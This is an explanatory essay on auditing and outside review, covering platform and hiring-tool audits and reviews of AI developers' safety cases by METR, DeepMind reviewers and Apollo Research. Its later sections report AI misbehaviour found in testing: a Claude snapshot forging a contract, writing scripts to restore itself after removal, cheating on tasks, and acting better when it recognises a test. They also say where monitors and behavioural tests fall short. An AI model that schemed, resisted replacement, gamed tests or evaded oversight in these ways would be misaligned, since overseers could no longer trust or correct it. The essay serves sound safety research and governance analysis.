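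In 2023 the European Commission adopted a delegated regulation for these audits that uses more of the methods of financial auditing. Auditors must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, and consider inherent, control and detection risk. They reach a separate conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that missed a reporting deadline could therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that neglected children's safety, so a reader comparing platforms has to look at the conclusions on each duty.

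The regulation defines materiality as the threshold beyond which a platform's deviations or misstatements would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions, but it sets no percentage. When a duty involves many similar cases, such as telling users why the platform removed their posts, an auditor can draw a sample and decide what share of failures is too large. The auditor has no similar set of cases to count when judging whether a platform took "reasonable" measures against a risk to public health.

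An invented video platform, Orvo, shows what can follow. Orvo has found that its recommendations lead some teenagers to videos about extreme dieting. In response it has added warning labels and a button that resets a user's recommendations. Three competent auditors could treat the same measures like this:

- One checks that managers approved the measures, that engineers installed them and that they work as designed. The auditor gives a positive conclusion.
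- Another sets up test accounts that behave like teenagers' accounts and finds that they receive 10% fewer dieting videos than before. The auditor considers that too small an improvement and gives a negative conclusion.
- Another asks for data on what real teenagers watched, learns that Orvo did not keep them, and declines to conclude.

Of these answers, the one based on paperwork and design is the hardest to defend, because the law uses the word "effective" and a button can work perfectly without reducing anyone's exposure. The choice between the other two is closer, because no rule sets how large a reduction must be, and test accounts may not behave like real teenagers. If Orvo's rival hired the lenient auditor and Orvo the strict one, the published opinions would reflect the auditors' standards more than teenagers' exposure to dieting videos.

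Platforms choose and pay these auditors. The act prohibits fees that depend on the result and limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same platform. For a year before and after the audit, the firm also may not sell the platform non-audit services related to the matters it audits. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless classify Article 37 auditors as "internal", because they work under a contract with the company they examine. They reserve "external" for people such as journalists and academics who choose their own targets. Those outsiders don't depend on the platform for fees, but they usually struggle to get its data. The act partly addresses this by allowing approved researchers to request data for studies of systemic risk. A regulator could use such a study to help check an auditor's conclusion.

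### Deciding what to fix in advance

New York's formula for hiring tools is precise, but it measures something that is a poor indicator of whether a tool is fair. Europeans want online platforms to take "effective" measures, which are hard to compare. Both problems are partly avoidable.

New York City could make audit results more comparable without changing the formula. If it required every employer to report its own data separately from any pooled data, Penrose would have to publish the 0.75 beside the 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, with the version of the tool and the dates of the data. They also want auditors to examine more groups than the law requires, which would make the audits more relevant. None of these changes would show whether a tool picks good employees, because that requires evidence about how people perform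 after they are hired, and an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

Jin and colleagues suggest a compromise for open standards. A standard can let each laboratory choose the acceptable error rate and the types of sample to test, but require it to write down its choices before testing, in terms specific enough that the program could fail. Maryland could still have accepted a false negative rate of 16% under such a standard, but it would have had to say so before it knew the result. The same approach would suit Article 37. Orvo or its auditor could state at the start of the year how large a fall in exposure would count as effective, and readers could object before the audit began.

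A company that sets its own target can choose an easy one. Jin and colleagues propose reducing that risk by involving people with opposing interests, such as defence lawyers, in writing the standard. This works better for a standard that many laboratories share than for a target that one platform sets for itself, which a regulator would probably have to review.

Demanding too much clarity also carries a risk. Lam and colleagues, whose firm audits hiring tools under Local Law 144, want criteria that allow an auditor to reach an "unambiguous opinion" on each point. That is easy for a selection rate or a missing document, but much harder for a platform's effect on public health. People who write criteria may be tempted to replace such hard questions with ones about whether a policy exists, a test that Orvo's reset button would pass.

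## Outside reviews of developers' written safety arguments

Orvo's auditor had to decide whether a reset button was "effective", although nobody had written down how the button was supposed to protect teenagers. Some AI developers do write down why they believe a model is safe, so outside reviewers can check that reasoning for flaws. A safety case is a document of this kind that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

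### Taking an argument apart

Suppose Larkfield claims that its new model would not help a criminal carry out a serious cyberattack. Its argument needs all four of these steps:

- The tests covered the skills that such an attack requires.
- The testers got as much out of the model as a criminal could.
- The model that Larkfield released is no better at hacking than the one it tested.
- A model with scores this low would be of little use to a criminal.

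Each step in a developer's safety argument is a smaller claim with its own evidence, such as test logs. The argument also rests on assumptions that nobody has checked, for instance that the model did not deliberately do badly on the tests.

A defeater is a reason why a step might fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim. For example, a real break-in with the model's help would contradict Larkfield's conclusion. Others only remove the support for a claim. Larkfield trained the model further after the tests, which does not prove that the model became a better hacker but leaves the third step without evidence. The reviewer lists the defeaters, asks the developer to answer them and judges whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

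When a safety argument needs every step to hold, small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the whole. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of four steps and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If the doubts are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is lowest when no two steps would ever fail together, because the four 10% chances of failure then add up to 40%, and highest when the steps would all fail together or not at all.

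| Confidence in each of four steps | Chance that all hold, if independent | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 60% |
| 80% | 41% | 20% |

Reviewers have to judge how confident they are in each step, and the table shows how much the result depends on those judgements. If one reviewer puts every step at 95% and another puts every step at 80%, they may feel that they roughly agree, but the first reviewer's overall figure is twice the second's. If the extra training cuts confidence in Larkfield's third step to 50%, the independent figure falls from 66% to 36%. Repeating the tests on the released model could settle that step and raise the figure to 73%.

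These figures are the chance that the argument holds, not the chance that the model is safe, because a model can be harmless for reasons its developer never gave.

### METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic presented the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework. It published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

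Anthropic considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on August 20 and took about ten weeks. A small team received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and evidence about the model's ability to work alone. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

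METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic had never penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception. A model penalised for this might learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, which would then look more innocent than it should. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

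The reviewers then asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the automated monitors that watch its models;
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model;
- how much more computing power had gone into the model than into its predecessors;
- how far training might have put pressure on the model's written reasoning;
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

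When asked about training pressure, Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. After investigating further, the company found that this might not be true and revised parts of the argument in the report. A reviewer who accepted the first answer would have repeated a claim that Anthropic later doubted.

METR was able to test Anthropic's reasoning much more thoroughly than its factual claims. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had managed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power.

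METR graded its objections by severity. A critical issue is likely to affect the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion, and a minor issue is very unlikely to matter. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic made revisions, the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

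Two of the significant issues concerned what a model can do without writing anything down. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a bad motive may not be a complex task, because training could make it a habit. For the same reason, the model might recognise tests without mentioning them (known as evaluation awareness) and behave better in them than elsewhere. The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data.

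METR's grades resemble materiality in a financial audit, except that Castell's auditor adds small errors together before comparing them with a threshold. METR defines each grade for a single issue and doesn't specify how many significant issues would amount to a critical one.

Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with this conclusion, but called the risk "low" in the summary of its review and "very low" in a later passage. METR attached no probability to either phrase, so readers can't tell whether the difference was deliberate.

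### Sound conclusions on weak evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time the reviewers asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised its report within three weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR (2026) released reviews of both versions, which show that the revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

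METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was "uncertain" about one of the main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model to recognise many of them. Outside testers had also seen misbehaviour that made METR doubt how much Anthropic's tests would catch. On METR's own programming tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR had not run or checked the two models' runs in the same way.

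Anthropic's private answers settled some objections and complicated others. In one exchange, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that the rest of the report contained undiscovered mistakes.

In its next review, METR went further and rejected Anthropic's argument, though it accepted the conclusion. The review covered one section of a risk report of more than 100 pages, also dated February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

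Anthropic's models did so well on its automated tests that the tests had mostly stopped being informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 40% would have chosen this answer, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" would not show that the chance was very low.

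Five of the 16 participants had at first answered differently. Three thought the model could probably do the job soon, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people whose answers suggested danger could bias the result even without pressure.

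Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other fields, so a model that could not automate it would not yet be able to automate dangerous work in biology either. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction, so the danger could exist without full automation.

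METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. PCAOB inspectors similarly fault auditors for insufficient evidence without finding the accounts wrong. The difference between a correct conclusion and sufficient evidence for it matters here because much of the reassuring evidence came from months of public use. That evidence can show that the release turned out well, but Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model.

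### Control over what reviewers publish

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic read each review before publication and made no changes in 2025. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its only redaction led METR to reword one minor issue.

A developer's power to veto publication makes favourable reviews harder to trust even if it is never used, because readers can't know whether a critical one would have been published. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly during the work that it was reviewing the reports, so readers would have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants companies' control limited to redactions in future. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers, none of which had the right to approve the text, but METR cautions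 that it did not design the pilot behind the report to provide robust accountability.

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, has piloted a similar review of an Anthropic risk report, using non-public data and Anthropic's answers to follow-up questions. SecureBio's published general rules for assessing models allow developers to point out confidential business information but not to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, discloses whether it has done so, and refuses any payment that depends on the result.

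An outside review may also never take place. In its 2026 framework, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, which is vague enough to be hard to break. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can now demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of Anthropic's Claude models did review that report, but a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer.

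### Reviewing the tests for gpt-oss

Reviewers can have more influence if they are consulted while a developer can still change its tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and retrain. It could not withdraw them later, so before the release it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and measured the result. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed a draft of the method.

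OpenAI's model card, the document it published with the models, lists 22 recommendations from these reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. It added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, created a new test of that skill with questions that had not leaked into training data, and replaced an outdated virology test with the current version. It also tried stronger software for getting the best performance out of the model.

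The count is useful because it shows that OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. But the reviewers only advised on a method, and OpenAI decided whether to release the models. The fact that OpenAI adopted half of the suggestions is also hard to interpret, since one important omission could matter more than all the improvements.

### Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts:

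1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

The second part looks stronger than Larkfield's chain of necessary steps because either inability would be enough. If a reviewer is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth, 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and the chances of being wrong are independent, the reviewer can be 96% confident (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that it lacks at least one. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging) could mislead DeepMind about both abilities at once. In the worst case, the second judgement adds no confidence and the figure stays at 80%.

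Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in all. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. The team worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft of the review.

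Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, to keep the group from settling too early on one view. The team then examined the case's purpose and scope, and independently worked out how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. Two members checked every step of the logic, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Others weighed the evidence and searched for counter-examples. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

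Some of the defeaters were gaps in definition. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that staff might connect to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not said what would make the case expire, although the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers constantly try to improve.

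Barrett and colleagues most directly challenged DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The team responded with two accidents in which ordinary checks failed even though nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

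The CrowdStrike example is a serious objection. If an honest mistake can pass a company's checks and cause severe harm, a deliberate error might do so without exceptional stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its losses were less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both accidents happened at other companies, and Google's controls may be better, but DeepMind had not described them in enough detail for the reviewers to tell.

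To weigh DeepMind's test results, the team asked how much more likely each result would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had that ability. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a test 95% of the time, and a stealthy model performing at its best would fail 10% of the time. A failure would then raise a reviewer's confidence that the model lacks stealth from 50% to about 90%. If stealthy models often underperformed on purpose and so failed 80% of the time, the same result would raise that confidence only to 54%.

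Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numbers of this kind because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They found the exercise valuable for the thinking it required, but had little direct use for its output.

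The counter-cases challenged DeepMind's reliance on tests of behaviour, human oversight, and evidence about the product alone. The objections to relying on oversight were that an AI system can produce more work than people can realistically check, and that tired or hurried staff tend to trust a machine. The objection to relying on product evidence alone was that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also want evidence about how the manufacturer works.

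These criticisms are severe partly because of the criteria the reviewers used. They judged the case as if DeepMind had relied on it to deploy the model, although they could not establish whether it had done so or whether the paper was exploratory research. They also faulted the case for departing from a method of writing safety cases that DeepMind had not promised to follow. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop the wider framework they applied. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. This is a more adversarial starting point than a financial auditor's scepticism.

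The team's main practical lesson is that reviewers should make their own list of dangers before they read the developer's, and then compare the two. Reviewers should also find out early what decision the safety case supports. With closer cooperation, Barrett and colleagues could have sent the case back almost at once and asked for the missing definitions, which would have saved much of the four person-months. They recommend that developers at least disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

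### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Both METR and the DeepMind reviewers assessed whether an argument was convincing. In work associated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Homewood and colleagues instead proposed compliance reviews, which assess whether a company has kept the commitments in its safety framework. Their proposal addresses six practical questions, including when reviews should happen and how the findings should affect the development and release of models. It gives a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each question, so a company could start with a modest review and expand it.

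Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to make companies more likely to follow their safety frameworks and to reassure people inside and outside the companies. The reviews cost money, could leak confidential information, and can damage a company's reputation if the reviewer finds that it broke its framework. The risk of that damage is also what pushes companies to comply.

A company can also meet commitments that are inadequate. Larkfield, for example, could have finished every test on time and still overlooked a danger that its framework omits.

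Developers can also change their promises. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. The Next Web reports that by August 2026 it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model could meet the old threshold but not the new one. A compliance reviewer would apply whichever wording was in force, and only an adequacy reviewer would ask whether the change was wise.

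Adequacy reviews are harder to standardise than compliance reviews because the reviewer has to supply the standard. The DeepMind reviewers, for example, had to define severe harm themselves before they could start. The reviewer also has to make value judgements that, in a compliance review, the developer has mostly made already. A reviewer could do both kinds of review, provided the report gives the two findings separately. A report that Larkfield kept its promise but that the promise was too weak is more useful than a single grade that averages the two findings.

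### How far experts agree

All these reviews depend on expert judgement, and there is little evidence on how reliable it is. Some indirect evidence comes from a test of a related skill, recognising promising research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others.

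Before discussion, researchers choosing between two proposals agreed with colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, as researchers who had not talked to each other agreed 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, which were fewer than one in five. Reviewers may therefore learn more from asking experts how confident they are than from having them talk until they agree.

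Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from the clearest cases, 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice on 60% of the pairs, and the other models' results were within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing.

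The models also made mistakes that would matter in a review. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A model with the same tendency might credit a safety case for addressing every heading in a template.

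The 77% measures agreement with one confident person's opinion, not how often experts are right, because the benchmark has no record of which proposals led to good research. It also covers only pairs chosen because that person saw a clear difference, so agreement on ordinary pairs would be lower. The comparison with the models is inexact because the human estimate combines scores that different people may have given to each proposal separately, while the models saw both proposals together.

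Judging a proposal is also a different task from reviewing a safety case. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and no developer to question. METR had weeks, private documents and a company that corrected its answers when pressed. More time and evidence might reduce disagreement among experts, or might increase it. A direct test would be to give several teams the same safety case and access, as Joyce gave 35 auditors the same file, and compare the defeaters they found as well as their verdicts.

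## Apollo Research's tests of Claude models

Apollo Research is a private company that tests AI models for scheming. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have let it examine their models. In 2025 Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In 2026 it ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment, because the model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

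### The advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to look for problems that its own staff might have missed. Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot, a copy of the model from partway through training.

Apollo Research ran a set of tasks in which a model can advance a goal by deceiving the people in charge. In a typical task, the model works for a fictional company, has a goal such as promoting renewable energy, and learns that its developers plan to replace it. The "no nudge" instructions only state the goal, while the "strong nudge" instructions add that nothing else matters.

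The snapshot schemed more than any model Apollo had studied, and did so at least occasionally without a nudge on almost every task. In one run it forged a contract that committed a fictional farming company to the snapshot's preferred policy, with invented signatures from a regulator and $5 billion in penalties for changing course. It also wrote scripts to restore its settings after its removal, but they contained a mistake and would probably have failed. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or to customers.

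Anthropic had seen similar behaviour and called the increase over an earlier Claude model "highly concerning". It blamed most of the behaviour on the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up, which it had not yet fixed. It also pointed out that the tests were artificial. Anthropic released a later version without results from Apollo's tests on it, and concluded from its own similar scenarios that this version behaved roughly like models already in use. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such advice and did not bring Apollo back for the final version.

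Apollo tested the released model anyway and published the results four weeks after the release, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. Without a nudge, the scheming rate had roughly halved, although it was still higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With a strong nudge, the rate had not changed significantly. These results fit poorly with Anthropic's explanation that the main fault was too much obedience, because fixing that should have reduced scheming most when the nudge was strong.

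Apollo also remained unsure whether its advice had been "overly cautious". It had not known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards would surround it, and it could not tell how behaviour in toy scenarios would carry over to real use. It described the advice as a soft recommendation that some readers had misunderstood, and reworded it to say that Anthropic should investigate the cause of the scheming and do more safety training before deploying the model. The new wording is more useful because the developer can see what would remove the objection.

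### No assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

When Apollo tested Opus 4, evaluation awareness was a minor problem. A model's written reasoning showed it recognising a test and acting on that in fewer than 1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed evaluation awareness in 54% to 80% of cases, according to a talk titled *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The two figures measure slightly different things, but the increase is too large for that to explain it.

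According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and its tests, Apollo received one snapshot of the model on January 24 and another on January 26. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model frequently mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. In a summary co-written with Anthropic, Apollo stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on February 5, ten days after it supplied the second snapshot.

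Apollo could reach a conclusion in 2025 partly because it had seen failures. A single run in which a model forges a contract shows that the model can do so, however artificial the scenario. In 2026 Apollo saw no failures, which is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the tests.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of real uses, and test runs are independent and resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used to set the sample size for Castell's invoices. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For large samples, this 95% upper limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

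| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The tester still has to judge what limit is low enough. A 1% rate may be tolerable for rude answers but would not be for sabotage.

Runs also have to be independent. Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries based on about 750 starting instructions. If such an audit found no failures and every query counted as independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.003%. If queries from the same starting instruction revealed nothing new, only 750 would count and the limit would be 0.4%. Anthropic cautions that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures.

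### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness undermines the assumption that test runs resemble real use. In an extreme case, a model might fail in 20% of real uses but behave perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, only 0.2% of runs will show a failure, and there is a 55% chance that 300 runs will show none. A tester who saw no failures would then report a failure rate below 1%, when the true rate in real use was 20%. If the model recognises every test, even three million runs will show no failures.

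More runs would help if the tester knew which ones the model had mistaken for real use. If there were 60 such runs out of 300, with no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 5%, and extra runs would lower it. But these runs may be the ones that give the model the least incentive to misbehave, so they might not represent the situations that matter.

Testers also can't rely on a model to say when it recognises an evaluation, so counting its remarks can mislead them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Opus 4.6 for three working days before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in the same system card. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it was better at recognising evaluations when asked. Given two conversations, it correctly identified which was an evaluation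 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing.

A model that recognises a test might still behave normally. To learn whether recognising a test affects its behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports such an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers deleted the model's remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic similarly suppressed the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

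Testers could adjust their 1% limit to compensate if recognizing a test always halved a model's failure rate. But they can't infer the size of the effect in a new Claude model from its size in o3, and an outside evaluator usually can't edit a model's reasoning or internal activity to measure it.

### The price of declining to conclude

Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 resembles an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, a statement that the evidence does not support a conclusion either way. Reporting that Apollo had tested the model and found nothing egregious would have been true but less honest, because it would have sounded like a pass.

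If Castell's auditor disclaims an opinion, investors and lenders will want to know why, and a listed company may be unable to file valid accounts. Apollo's statement, by contrast, had no formal effect on the release, and it fills only a short passage in a document of more than 200 pages. Anthropic's safety framework left the chief executive and another senior official to decide which safeguards the model needed. If Larkfield had promised "an outside assessment before release", it could even argue that it had kept the promise by hiring an evaluator who reached no conclusion.

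An absence of findings can also falsely reassure readers. Days after the release, Anthropic claimed in its sabotage report that its alignment assessment, which included external testing, had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 (quoted in METR, 2026). The claim is literally true, and UK AISI's results gave it some support. But a reader who didn't know about Apollo's statement could easily have counted Apollo among the testers who had cleared the model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic treated as a minor detail something that should have caused alarm.

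A release may still be right when an evaluator declines to reach a conclusion. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, supported the release but thought that Anthropic's assessment process was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for a more capable model. A developer could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what to do if an evaluator can't reach a conclusion, such as allowing more time or restricting the model's use until someone can.

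UK AISI dealt with the same problem by giving a qualified conclusion. It reported that Opus 4.6 had not sabotaged safety research in any of its tests, but warned that the model might behave differently outside them. It did the same for two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. A qualified conclusion gives readers more information than a disclaimer, but only works if they read as far as the warning.

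Apollo did not routinely decline to report findings. Its *Scheming research* lists its assessments up to July 2026. Apollo reported findings for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released on the same day as Opus 4.6. In May 2026 it reported on Meta's Muse Spark, although that model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In July it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it chose for comparison. The list includes no Claude model after Opus 4.6, but that alone doesn't show whether Apollo declined, Anthropic did not ask, or there was some other reason.

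Some of these findings need less evidence than a general verdict on safety. Apollo can compare a new model with older ones on the same tests without knowing how any of them behaves in real use. The comparison fails if the new model is better at recognising the tests, because that alone could make it look safer. Evaluation awareness is also a finding in itself, so Apollo could report it for Muse Spark even if it made the other results harder to interpret. Without a published standard for when awareness is too high, outsiders can't tell whether Apollo treated the models consistently.

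### Can behavioural tests support the claims?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the problem would remain even if evaluators had more time. They say laws and policies increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe. Behavioural tests record what a model does under test, and a model that hides a dangerous goal throughout testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

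They accept that behavioural testing can show that a model has a particular skill, or measure its bias on a defined task. They object to using it to show that a property is absent. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim.

Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model:

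- a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity;
- activation patching, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to see which ones cause a behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment and compare the results with minimum thresholds set in advance, independently of the developer. The verifier would publish the result even if the checks failed.

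In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the flags would be false alarms. They accept that internal evidence could become fragile too, because a probe can detect a pattern that plays no part in the dangerous behaviour. They hope that agreement between different methods will reduce this risk. They also concede that secure environments can't yet handle the full set of checks on the largest models.

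The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that regulators rarely need proof that a hidden goal is absent, only good reason to think the risk is low enough. A safety case can combine behavioural tests with monitoring, security and limits on what the model can do. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Opus 4.6 despite its doubts about the tests. Seth and Sankarapu answer that combined arguments work in aviation partly because physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and nothing comparable limits frontier AI. This is a good reason to demand wide safety margins, but it doesn't show that a combined argument must fail. Their claim about what the law demands is also weaker than their claim about testing, because they checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their survey against the original text and accept that a company may comply through documentation alone.

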